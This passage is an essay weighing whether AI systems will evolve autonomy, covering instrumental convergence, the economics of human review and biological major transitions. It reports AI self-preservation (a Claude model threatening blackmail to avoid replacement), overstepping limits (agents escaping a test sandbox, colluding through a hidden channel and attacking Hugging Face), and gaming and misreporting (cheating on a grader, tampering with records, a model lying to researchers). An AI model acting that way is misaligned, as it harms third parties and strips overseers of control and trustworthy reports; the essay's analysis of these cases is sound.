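Boudry published his criticisms in May 2026 in a Quillette article, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, then condensed them into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but thought Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close it was. PNAS published their reply on 2 July.

In the reply, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, they argue that policy must address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that people who apply this principle consider the dangers of a new technology but tend to ignore the harm of doing without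 it. His examples include nuclear power, whose opponents prolonged the use of deadlier fossil fuels, and Golden Rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. He does see a case for a narrower rule for catastrophic and irreversible risks.

Planning for the worst expert forecast also leads to the same advice whether that forecast has a 1 per cent or a 50 per cent chance of coming true, so it is a poor guide to how much people should give up. This problem matters less for the most urgent measure, a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Boudry and his opponents both support such a ban, and it would sacrifice few of AI's benefits.

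They disagree more deeply about deception. Müller and colleagues say deception can arise from training as well as evolution, and that it gives AI systems leverage over people. Boudry replies that real deception serves the deceiver's interests. A moth whose wings mimic something else may not know it is deceiving anyone, but the genes for the pattern spread because the deception works. He sees nothing comparable in a deployed language model, because its future copies don't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

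This is less convincing for a model that has not yet been released. Suppose two models have the same dangerous fault, and one hides it from its testers. The company withdraws the model with the visible fault and releases the other, which then has millions of users and serves as the basis for the next version. Successful deception has then affected which model people copy. One release is far fewer than the many generations of selection that Boudry has in mind, but repeated releases could favour whatever faults the testers missed.

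Müller and colleagues cite tests showing that AI systems are getting better at copying themselves. They think this improvement creates an opportunity for feral evolution but is not yet a result of it.

On 10 July PNAS published a letter that turned from this dispute to its practical consequences. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios useful but too vague to enforce. They want regulators to examine the whole system around a model for five properties:

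- it can create copies or new instances of itself;
- its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions;
- it can vary, for example by rewriting or retraining itself;
- something selects among the variants, such as a benchmark, a market or success at evading detection;
- it can act on the outside world through a browser, cloud computing, a robot or the like.

Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, so that investigators could trace bad behavior back through earlier prompts, memories and merged models. They would also set fixed conditions for release. For example, an agent could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and its developer would have to be able to revoke each variant.

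Rana and Singh's proposal would make part of the dispute testable. The Darwin Gödel Machine has inheritance, variation and selection, but people's software makes the copies and people set the tests. An auditor could check whether either of those facts had changed without first deciding whether AI systems have interests. The proposal's weakness is that listing properties doesn't establish how much of each is too much. Some of the release conditions are clear prohibitions, but Rana and Singh give no numerical threshold for persistence or variation.

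### Self-preservation without selection

Some philosophers and AI researchers expect AI systems to protect themselves even without selection. Nick Bostrom and Stephen Omohundro developed the argument from instrumental convergence, which holds that many different goals require the same means. A robot can't fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't value its own existence. The same reasoning applies to acquiring resources and preventing changes to its goals. If the argument is right, domestication could fail even if people controlled all copying, because the dangerous behaviour would come from pursuing goals that people had chosen.

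Boudry explains his doubts in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*. Animals need to survive in almost every situation to reproduce, so evolution gave them a persistent drive to stay alive. A chess program's goal extends only to the game. No chess program resists a reboot when it is about to win, even though it can't win once unplugged. He thinks developers should make every AI goal conditional, so that a system pursues it only while running and always subject to further instructions.

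In one test, Anthropic's Claude model learned that a fictional executive planned to replace it, and it threatened to expose his affair. Boudry regards this as role-play, because the scenario's details pushed the model towards blackmail. A reader of the Human Progress newsletter objected that models that sometimes act to prevent a shutdown are not completely indifferent to it. Boudry replied that the model still doesn't care about being shut down, any more than a model that writes love letters is in love. He still considers role-play dangerous enough that people should not give today's agents unrestricted access to their email and bank accounts.

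In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the argument with decision theory, asking what a superintelligent agent would probably choose if it were rational and its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. Something may be useful to have but not worth the effort of getting. An agent that only wants to deliver a carton of milk as soon as possible, for example, would be foolish to stop and accumulate resources. But Gallow does find a bias towards keeping one's desires unchanged, and towards choices that leave less to chance and offer more options later.

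Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe, which limits what anyone can infer from rationality alone. But developers don't pick goals at random. They often reward systems for completing long, difficult tasks, where more time, access and computing power usually help.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. It ran them as agents in an environment cut off from the internet and disabled some safeguards to measure their full abilities. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

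ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* summarizes what OpenAI and outside investigators found. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately discovered a shared channel in an internal store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They knew the attack was outside their assignment, and a few refused to take part. About one in five looked into ways to tamper with their own records. After Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, they attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure until OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July.

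The marking scheme may have encouraged the agents to cheat. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors found that an agent received the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or got caught cheating, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays an article in Fortune. An agent that couldn't solve a problem therefore lost no marks by trying to cheat. If agents had lost as many marks for getting caught as they gained for a correct answer, cheating would have raised an agent's expected score only if it had a better than even chance of escaping detection.

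Boudry is right that this behaviour didn't come from blind selection in the wild. The agents earned no money and bought no computing power. They used machines without permission, but other people paid for those machines. There were also no generations in which the agents that escaped left more offspring.

But the agents had narrow goals, as he recommends, and still carried out the attack. A chess program can act only on the board, whereas these agents could search a network, steal access and hide what they had done. During a test, a narrow goal can give an agent the same reasons to acquire resources and avoid interference that Bostrom and Omohundro describe. The agents may only have been imitating human hackers, but the damage to Hugging Face would have been the same.

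The incident also supports Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's point about linked traits. In its report, OpenAI calls persistence valuable but warns that it can amplify misalignment, a system's departure from what people want. An agent that keeps trying after a setback solves more problems, but it also keeps trying to get past security barriers. Developers who reward persistence can get both effects. According to Financiarul, companies run tens of thousands of training exercises at once and rely on other AI models to monitor them, so staff can see scores rise without noticing the bad habits behind them. Developers are therefore deliberately selecting for results while only partly knowing how the models achieve them.

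### The model OpenAI held back

The fate of GPT-6.1 Astra looks more like domestication. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but dropped the plan in late September. The model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But in internal tests, it tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, who works on safety systems at OpenAI, said it had regressed in two respects, which the company identified as staying within its scope and authorization, and accurately telling users what work it had done (etnet, 2026, *【ＡＩ】OpenAI因安全隱患取消發布最新AI模型*).

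Müller, Steels and Szathmáry could point out that control got worse in a model designed to do more by itself, as a positive covariance would produce. One model can't establish such a link, since a training mistake might have caused the regression. Boudry could answer that OpenAI noticed the problem and refused to release the model despite intense competition, much as a breeder keeps a promising but vicious dog from mating. Both would have a point, because the unwanted trait appeared and people selected against it.

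The restraint was brief and didn't reduce the demand for autonomy. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and presented it as its most capable model for complex professional projects, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company said that the model followed users' directions more closely when making slides, documents and spreadsheets. That is welcome, but formatting a spreadsheet as requested is a different skill from not touching an app without permission. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

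Release decisions also don't cover models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI found that most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack came from a research model it had never released. Customers had no chance to reject that model, and OpenAI still ran many copies of it.

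## Does economic competition favour autonomous machines?

OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because the model exceeded its instructions, yet within two months the company was selling a successor for complex professional projects. Customers pay for machines that need less attention, and a company that stops improving its machines risks losing customers to rivals. This commercial pressure could make machines more autonomous without any law of evolution, and it is the kind of cause Popper thought a forecast needs. Its strength depends largely on what supervision costs a firm and how much of the damage from mistakes the firm must pay for.

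### The price of a person in the loop

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran a charity evaluator, suggested that even very advanced AI could remain a tool. A map program, for example, works out the best route and displays it, but the driver decides whether to follow it. In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that AI systems that act for people will replace those that only advise, because people want directions only as a way to reach their destination.

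The essay relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. As engineers speed up one step of a process, the remaining steps take up a growing share of the total time. Suppose software works on a task for 90 minutes and a person then checks the result for 10. Dropping the check raises output by only 11 per cent. If the software becomes ten times faster, it finishes in 9 minutes but the check still takes 10, so dropping it more than doubles output.

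But that calculation concerns the delay on a single task. A firm with thousands of tasks can hire more reviewers, if it can afford them, and complete as many tasks per day as before. Speed is decisive only where a late answer is worthless, as in high-frequency trading, where programs trade within fractions of a second. Trading firms let these programs act alone, and when one malfunctions, losses can mount before anyone understands why. In August 2012, Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes because of faulty software.

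Human involvement can also make the result worse. Gwern gives the example of advanced chess, in which each player uses a chess program. In the 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

The essay's other main argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to learn from, or how long to think, learns more efficiently. This is plausible, but choosing which part of an image to examine is very different from choosing whom to send money to. A company can give a system complete freedom over its own calculations and still require a person to approve everything it does in the outside world.

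Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the economic argument from single firms to whole societies. They expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind and perhaps become unable to compete. A company can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power, and it pays no payroll tax or minimum wage for the copy. Firms and workers who expect automation also have less reason to invest in skills that machines may soon supply, which makes replacing the workers more attractive.

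Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy has mostly served people because it depended on their work and spending. If it no longer depends on their work, people might stay comfortable but lose influence over what it produces. In the worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until they couldn't afford necessities. Neither outcome requires goal autonomy, since the machines could be following a company's instructions to make a profit. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. A more basic gap is that Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how much oversight would cost a firm or how much it would save.

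### When checking pays

Suppose it costs a firm $20 to have a person review an AI agent's work on a task. The review catches 80 per cent of errors, and each error costs the firm $1,000. If the agent makes an error in 5 per cent of tasks, review saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $40 per task, twice what it costs. If a better model cuts the error rate to 2 per cent, review saves only $16, and the firm is $4 better off without it. The break-even point moves with the cost of an error:

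| Cost of an error to the firm | Error rate above which review pays |
|---|---|
| $100 | 25% |
| $1,000 | 2.5% |
| $10,000 | 0.25% |

A firm that stops reviewing at a 2 per cent error rate isn't reckless, and a rival that keeps reviewing has to charge more or earn less. But if each error costs $10,000, the firm that reviews has the advantage until the error rate falls below 0.25 per cent. Firms tend to give better agents more important work, so they may stop reviewing old tasks but keep reviewing new ones.

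The outcome is worse if the firm doesn't bear the full cost of its errors. Suppose an error still does $1,000 of damage but the firm pays only a tenth of it, leaving the rest to customers or strangers. Even at a 5 per cent error rate, review then saves the firm only $4 a task. The firm gains $16 a task by skipping review, while everyone else loses $36. A rival that reviews its work has costs $16 a task higher, so competition pushes both firms towards too little supervision.

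Errors can also spread, because an agent builds on its own earlier work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a formula for the average cost of an action:

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here a is the share of actions nobody reviews, c is the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action if errors don't spread, and β measures how strongly errors spread. The total cost is lowest where its slope, −c + h + 2βha, is zero, so the best share to leave unreviewed is (c − h)/(2βh), if that lies between 0 and 1.

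For the firm that pays $1,000 for each error, h is $16 at a 2 per cent error rate, counting only the harm that review would prevent. If errors didn't spread, the firm would review nothing at that rate. With β at 1.5, it should leave only about 8 per cent of actions unreviewed. The unreviewed share rises to 78 per cent at an error rate of 0.75 per cent, and below 0.625 per cent, full autonomy is cheapest. The formula is conceptual and the value of β is only an illustration, but the result suggests that firms should supervise long chains of actions much more closely than separate tasks with the same error rate.

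Reviewers may also get worse at their job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI wears down the abilities that reliable oversight requires. If the reviewer in the example went from catching 80 per cent of errors to 40, review at a 5 per cent error rate would prevent only $20 of losses, the same amount it costs. A firm could then reasonably abandon oversight even though its agent had not improved. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to design agents that help overseers keep their judgment and skills.

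### People who act for the machine

Estep describes another way commercial incentives could transfer control. Today's language models have no fixed goal of their own to protect, because each user brings a different one. But the companies that own the models already protect, improve and supply them.

He calls his thesis "instrumental succession". People start by doing these things on the AI's behalf and gradually let the AI help, until it makes many of the decisions itself. He compares this to a car with dual controls whose software learns from the driver and takes over one situation after another until the steering wheel no longer does anything. As evidence, he cites Anthropic's report that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

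The first half of the thesis is plainly true, but it would be true of many valuable possessions. Racehorse owners feed, guard, insure and breed their horses, and this has not given the horses control of the stables. Estep could answer that an AI system can learn to manage a data centre, whereas a horse can't learn to manage a stable. That difference is real, so the thesis depends on how far owners delegate decisions. Anthropic's figure measures who writes the code, not who decides its purpose, and Estep acknowledges that the company's engineers still direct and review the work. He wants people to shape the transfer in its early and middle stages, and asks whether owners would later want to switch off a system that controlled critical infrastructure.

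### The request for a model

In a 2023 paper, Hendrycks argued that selection would favour selfish AI. The economist Tyler Cowen objected, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, that the paper offered verbal arguments where evolutionary biology and economics would use models. One of the two features he wanted in a model was that people fund and recommend the AI systems that please them. Few employers look for ruthless assistants, so it isn't obvious that they would pay for ruthless software.

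The other was that people can use contracts like those that align an employee's interests with an employer's. If an agent cares only about its average reward, for example, an owner can sell it the business for a fixed fee and let it keep the profits, which gives it a strong reason to work well. Cowen adds that people would stop investing in AI systems that shirked completely. Such contracts work for an agent that wants money and has something to lose. It is unclear what today's models would lose by breaking a contract, so for now the incentives have to apply to the models' owners.

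The economists Ide and Talamàs have since modelled parts of the problem in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023). In their model, workers in firms handle routine problems and pass the hard ones to more knowledgeable "solvers". The model compares autonomous AI, which can do these jobs alone, with AI that can only assist people. The economy produces more with autonomous AI, as expected, since a firm can still use an autonomous system as an assistant whenever that is more profitable. The most knowledgeable people gain most from autonomous AI, while the least knowledgeable gain most from AI that can only assist. This supports the economic case for delegation, but the model covers knowledge and time, not the ruthlessness that concerned Hendrycks.

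Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, address supervision more directly. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result falls much less because it depends on human time. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. They think chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code succeeded first because a user can judge the results in seconds. For longer and riskier work, each firm comes to profit from leaving the results unverified while hidden damage accumulates outside the firm, as in the example where the firm pays a tenth of the cost.

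They also expect a shortage of competent reviewers. Junior staff learn by doing routine work, so automating that work reduces the future supply of experts. Firms could use AI to check AI, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two systems may share blind spots. The earlier example suggests that firms will use AI reviewers anyway. If an AI review costs $1 a task and each error costs $1,000, at a 2 per cent error rate the review pays for itself by catching one error in twenty. A firm can therefore profit from a very poor reviewer, and may wrongly conclude that it can replace a good one.

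Other models show that the answer depends heavily on the assumptions. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) looks for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no participant gains by changing only their own choice. It finds that when some agents are far more powerful than others, the weaker ones, including people, don't adopt the stronger agents' services at all. That would severely limit demand for autonomy. However, standard trade theory holds that a weaker party can gain from trading with one that is better at everything, because the stronger party's time is limited too. The equilibrium is therefore possible, but it gives little reason to expect demand to collapse.

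*Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) treats people and machines symmetrically, as two populations that use resources. Another set of slides, *Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Korinek, 2018), maps which combinations of the two populations can persist. When machines are not very productive, they compete with people for resources, and when they are more productive, both can benefit. The result also depends on who commands the resources. Machines might accumulate resources lawfully, by being more productive or more patient than people, or take them outside the market. Korinek notes that one can think of the machines in this model as emancipated. The model therefore helps explain what would happen if machines owned property, but it does not explain why their owners would allow them to.

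Cowen asked for models in which AI systems compete for human approval, but none of these models includes that competition. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) still presents the consequences of handing decisions to AI as open questions for economists.

### Bounded services and liability

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler argued that companies could automate almost everything, including the development of new AI, with a large collection of services that each do a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might translate a document, and another might design or test a circuit. Customers would get the benefits of very capable AI without anyone building a single general-purpose agent with long-term plans of its own.

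Drexler's proposal conflicts with Gwern's essay less than it seems to. A trading program has a great deal of operational autonomy, since it acts alone thousands of times a day, but it can only place orders, and its owner can limit its losses. When Knight Capital's software failed, American regulators already required brokers to have such limits, and they fined the firm $12 million because its limits were inadequate. Drexler's boundaries are harder to enforce on an agent that can write software and search a network. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a bounded task, and they went outside its boundaries to complete it.

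Boudry and Friederich point to industries in which competition has coexisted with increasing safety. Airlines compete for passengers who care strongly about safety, so they investigate accidents thoroughly and publicise their safety records. After terrorists bombed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the airline's security failures led to expensive legal settlements that helped to bankrupt it. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, although critics had predicted that the race to build cheap reactors would erode safety.

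They make this conditional on customers who care about safety, strict regulation and liability laws. Such conditions make a company pay for a larger share of the damage, which makes review worthwhile in the earlier example. These safeguards don't always work in time. Boeing, under pressure to match a more efficient Airbus, gave its 737 MAX software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on data from a single sensor. Two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019 before regulators around the world grounded the aircraft.

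Aviation also became safer as its machines became more autonomous. Autopilots handle most of a typical flight, and Gwern doubts that human pilots now improve safety overall. Airlines still carry two pilots, largely because regulators require them. The comparison with aviation is therefore a good argument against the fear that competition must produce dangerous machines, but it gives no reason to expect machines that need more supervision.

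AI will probably be harder to regulate than nuclear reactors or aircraft. A reactor has a fairly short list of well-understood ways to fail, such as losing its coolant, but Boudry and Friederich concede that nobody can list in advance everything that could go wrong with a general-purpose AI system. AI failures can also be harder to notice than a plane crash. If an agent wrongly rejects one loan application in fifty, the applicants may never find out, in which case they can't sue.

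Where people can trace the harm, courts can make companies pay for it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave him wrong advice about bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Insurers could add to this pressure by charging more to cover unreviewed work. If each error costs $1,000 and the error rate is 5 per cent, expected losses are $50 per unreviewed task and $10 per reviewed one. If the insurer charged the $40 difference, a company would save money by paying $20 for a review. But the insurer would need reliable error rates, and if thousands of its clients used the same model, a single fault could produce claims from all of them at once.

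The law might instead come to permit less oversight. Company directors have a duty to take reasonable care, and *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that if software outperforms human tax specialists, directors could meet that duty without paying a person to check its work. The paper considers the erosion of oversight inevitable. Oversight is likely to erode where software is demonstrably better, but governments can require a person for other reasons, as they do in cockpits.

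### How much freedom people give agents

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) provides the most detailed public evidence on delegation, covering the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and its customers' own agents. Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted, and this hardly changed over several months. The longest one in a thousand of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was steady across new model releases, so Anthropic infers that users' growing trust and ambition contributed to it, along with better models.

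People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for people with around 750. Some of this difference may arise because people who dislike delegating have less reason to keep using the agent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its stretches of work compared with 5 per cent for beginners. They had apparently switched from approving every step to watching for problems, a cheaper form of supervision that the $20 example leaves out.

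Among the customers' agents, people were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. This fits the argument that checking becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, although the stakes alone would suggest the opposite pattern. Overall, 73 per cent of actions seemed to involve a person. Only 0.8 per cent seemed irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions in a sample of nearly a million. Claude itself made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see other companies' models or any checks its customers carried out later. Nearly half of the activity was software engineering, where it is unusually easy to test work and undo mistakes.

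Evidence on what firms gain is less consistent. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Buyers of operational autonomy hope for such results, but these figures come from the company that sells the product. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, and METR had trouble repeating the trial because many programmers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI. Demand for autonomy evidently depends on the gains buyers believe they get, which can differ from the actual gains.

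Buyers can also change their minds. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service staff. The following year its chief executive admitted that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company started recruiting people again.

### Which kinds of autonomy people buy

All this evidence concerns operational autonomy. The commercial case for it is strong, because a machine that needs less attention saves its owner wages and time. Buyers also pay for a little organismal autonomy, such as a robot's ability to recharge itself, but only where it is cheaper than hiring a technician. A vacuum cleaner that could rebuild its own motor, for example, would cost far more than replacing an ordinary one.

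Goal autonomy is harder to sell. A shop owner might tell an agent to increase sales and let it decide how, but would get nothing for the money if the agent replaced that goal with an unrelated one. The best commercial argument for goal autonomy is probably in research, where finding a good question is a valuable part of the work, but even there the people paying usually want to choose among the questions.

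Goal autonomy could nevertheless arise as a side effect. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees that companies build agents because users want them. But it claims that training AI systems to be more effective also tends to make them more driven, whether or not their makers intend it. If so, buyers would be selecting for goal autonomy without wanting it, much as breeders can change one trait by selecting for another. Buyers would have reason to reject it once it caused them losses, but little reason if the losses fell on someone else.

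The incentives are mostly against reproductive autonomy. AI companies charge for the use of their models, so a model that gave away copies of itself would undermine its owner's business. Estep lists preventing counterfeits among the things controllers already do for their systems. Every running copy also uses computing power that somebody has to pay for. Companies do let agents start other agents to share a job, but with the owner's permission and at the owner's expense.

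Criminals are the clearest exception, because the author of a computer worm wants it to spread without permission. A lawful business could also make self-copying possible by accident. Kulveit and colleagues mention the possibility that some AI systems will effectively own themselves, and an agent with its own income could rent a server and install a copy of itself there without asking anyone. But a firm can give an agent a budget for a particular job and keep the profits itself, which it has a financial reason to do.

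## Could humans and machines become parts of one evolving unit?

A firm that pays its AI agents' costs and keeps their earnings prevents them from becoming independent. Some evolutionary biologists think the history of life suggests that machines will form combinations of this kind rather than live on their own. In several of the largest steps in that history, separate organisms combined into bigger ones and gave up much of their independence. If people and AI systems are starting to combine in a similar way, the combination could become more autonomous while people, machines or both become less so.

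Biologists call such a step a major transition, in which units that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. Genes joined to form chromosomes, single cells formed animals and plants, and solitary insects formed colonies. The members are sometimes close relatives, like the cells of an animal, but the two microbes that formed the first eukaryotic cell were unrelated. Any union of people and AI would be more like the union of those microbes.

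### Bigger wholes, simpler parts

One of those microbes was the bacterium that became the mitochondrion. About two billion years ago, another microbe, called an archaeon, took it in without digesting it. Some of the bacterium's genes then moved to the cell's nucleus and others disappeared. According to *Mitochondria and Epigenetic Regulation*, the DNA left in a human mitochondrion is about 16,600 bases long and codes for only 13 proteins. A mitochondrion uses more than a thousand kinds of protein, so genes in the nucleus now code for about 99 per cent of them. A mitochondrion can still copy its DNA and divide, but only inside a cell.

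The cells of an animal have lost independence too. An amoeba hunts, defends itself and divides when it has grown enough. A human skin cell gets its food from the blood and divides only when signals from other cells allow it. A mature red blood cell has no nucleus and can't divide. But the body as a whole has far more organismal autonomy than an amoeba. Rosslenbroich described the same pattern in symbiosis, where the partners lose autonomy and the combination gains it.

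McShea (2015), in *Three Trends in the History of Life*, fits these losses into a larger pattern. The pattern begins with a rise in hierarchy, the number of levels at which organisms contain what were once separate organisms. By his dates, bacteria appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, eukaryotic cells 2 billion, multicellular individuals 600 million, and colonies of multicellular animals 480 million. The gaps between these dates shrink from 1.5 billion years to 120 million, but no new level has appeared in the 480 million years since, four times as long as the last gap. McShea doesn't count human societies as a new level, because many animals formed colonies earlier, and those colonies were more tightly bound. He also cites a study that found moves up and down the hierarchy equally common, which suggests a passive trend.

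As new levels appeared, their parts became more varied. Sponges have about 10 types of cell and humans more than 200. The parts also became simpler inside, a loss McShea calls the complexity drain. He assumed that nearly all cells share a standard set of structures, then counted the other kinds that biologists had reported in various cells. Single-celled organisms averaged 5.5 extra kinds, animal cells 2.8 and land-plant cells 2.4. Choanoflagellates, the closest single-celled relatives of animals, averaged 4.6, so the difference probably arose after animals began to evolve. Ant colonies show a similar pattern one level up. Species with larger colonies and more castes have smaller individuals, and in some species the workers have no ovaries. McShea proposes that selection saves resources by removing structures that a specialised part no longer needs, but he admits that he has no positive evidence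 for this.

McShea then adds an argument he calls "vague, hand-waving, and improbable-sounding". He proposes that as the whole becomes more autonomous, its parts undergo "machinification". They become efficient and reliable at one job, but rigid and dependent on stable surroundings, as a car depends on roads and mechanics. Machinification would also protect the whole, because a part that can pursue its own advantage may destroy it, as cancer can. The argument is weakest where it infers that simpler parts are less autonomous. A white blood cell still crawls through tissue and hunts bacteria, and counting its internal structures doesn't measure how well it does so. McShea accepts that biologists need measurable definitions of autonomy and machinification before they can test the idea.

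Even without the last argument, the mitochondrion and the red blood cell show that greater autonomy at one level can depend on less autonomy at another. Anyone who extends the trend to machines therefore has to say whether the machines will be wholes or parts of a larger one.

### Inheriting an AI

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), Paul Rainey, a biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology in Germany, explains how people and AI could come to evolve as one unit. He applies Lewontin's conditions to pairs made up of a person and an AI device. People already reproduce and resemble their parents. AI devices don't, but Rainey argues that society could supply the missing reproduction and inheritance.

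He calls this kind of outside support scaffolding, and illustrates it with pond bacteria that grow in mats around separate reeds. When one mat grows too heavy and sinks, a cell from another mat drifts to the empty reed and starts a new mat, which resembles the one the cell came from. The bacteria have evolved no way of reproducing as a group, but the spacing of the reeds allows mats to have offspring and compete for reeds.

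Rainey also reports an experiment with two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. The researchers put both strains into 60 small wells, where an even mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours they kept 30 of these communities and used two samples of about 100 cells from each to start the next 60. When they chose the 30 at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every community after 35 rounds, but when they chose the yellowest, the mixtures survived. Selecting whole communities overcame the green strain's advantage, even though the strains started with no means of staying together.

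For people, the scaffold would be a rule, such as a law requiring everyone to have an AI device and parents to copy its contents, including whatever it had learned from them, to a device for each child. Families would then pass on an AI along with their genes. Rainey points out that parents already hand down phones with their apps and data. He expects selection to make people and their AIs more dependent on each other until they no longer need the rule. He also fears that a government or a religious group could serve its own aims by altering what parents pass on.

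Rainey thinks it very unlikely that groups of people alone could become units of this kind, because members would gain by breaking costly group rules. Some biologists disagree. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a model in which early human groups and their distinctive cultures together formed such units more than half a million years ago. If biologists can't agree whether our species has already gone through such a transition, they will probably find it hard to recognise one that is just beginning.

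### Rainey's three routes

In 2025 Rainey and Michael Hochberg, of the University of Montpellier, published an opinion piece in PNAS arguing that people and AI could come to function as one individual on which selection acts. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reproduces the opening paragraphs, in which Rainey and Hochberg imagine an AI system that spreads through a whole society. It doesn't reproduce, but it persists, learns from people and influences what they do. People would provide reproduction and energy while AI served as the informational hub, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), which lists AI's influence on people's choice of partners and careers among the early signs of such a change. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?*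 (2025) notes that Rainey and Hochberg find it difficult to predict whether the change would be adaptive.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, specifies more exactly what would count as such a transition. "Autogenic" means that the new part arises within a lineage, as AI arises from human work, instead of joining from outside. Rainey thinks such a transition would be easy to miss, because people would still see the new part as their tool. He distinguishes three routes to such a transition.

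| Form of AI | What reproduces | Could a new evolutionary individual result? |
|---|---|---|
| a lasting system that people retrain and update | people only | not by this route alone |
| AI lineages in partnership with people | people and AI, separately at first | yes, if the partners come to reproduce together |
| an AI that parents pass to their children | the person and the AI as a pair | yes, and Rainey considers this the clearest case |

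Even a lasting system of people and AI isn't a new evolutionary individual, because the combination has no offspring. If people who follow an AI's medical advice have more surviving children, any inherited tendency to follow advice will spread, but this is ordinary natural selection on people in changed surroundings. Similarly, after people began keeping cattle, the ability to digest milk as an adult spread in several populations, yet people and cattle didn't merge into one organism. Rainey allows for a borderline case in which institutions let people have children only in conjunction with particular AI systems. Even then, he says, the combination would remain largely outside full evolutionary individuality unless it reproduced.

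This considerably weakens the 2025 proposal, since Rainey says today's language models broadly fit the description of a lasting system. The models could help a new individual form, much as the reeds did for the mats, but something else would have to make the combination reproduce. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) also stresses that his 2026 paper sets out the conditions for a transition but doesn't predict one.

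### A lineage that escaped

A new lineage that arises inside an organism can also leave it. Canine transmissible venereal tumour began in a single dog thousands of years ago. Its cells pass from dog to dog, mainly during mating, and have continued to evolve long after the first dog died. Tasmanian devils and several kinds of shellfish also have transmissible cancers. Rainey uses these cancers to show that an organism can give rise to a separate evolving population that harms it.

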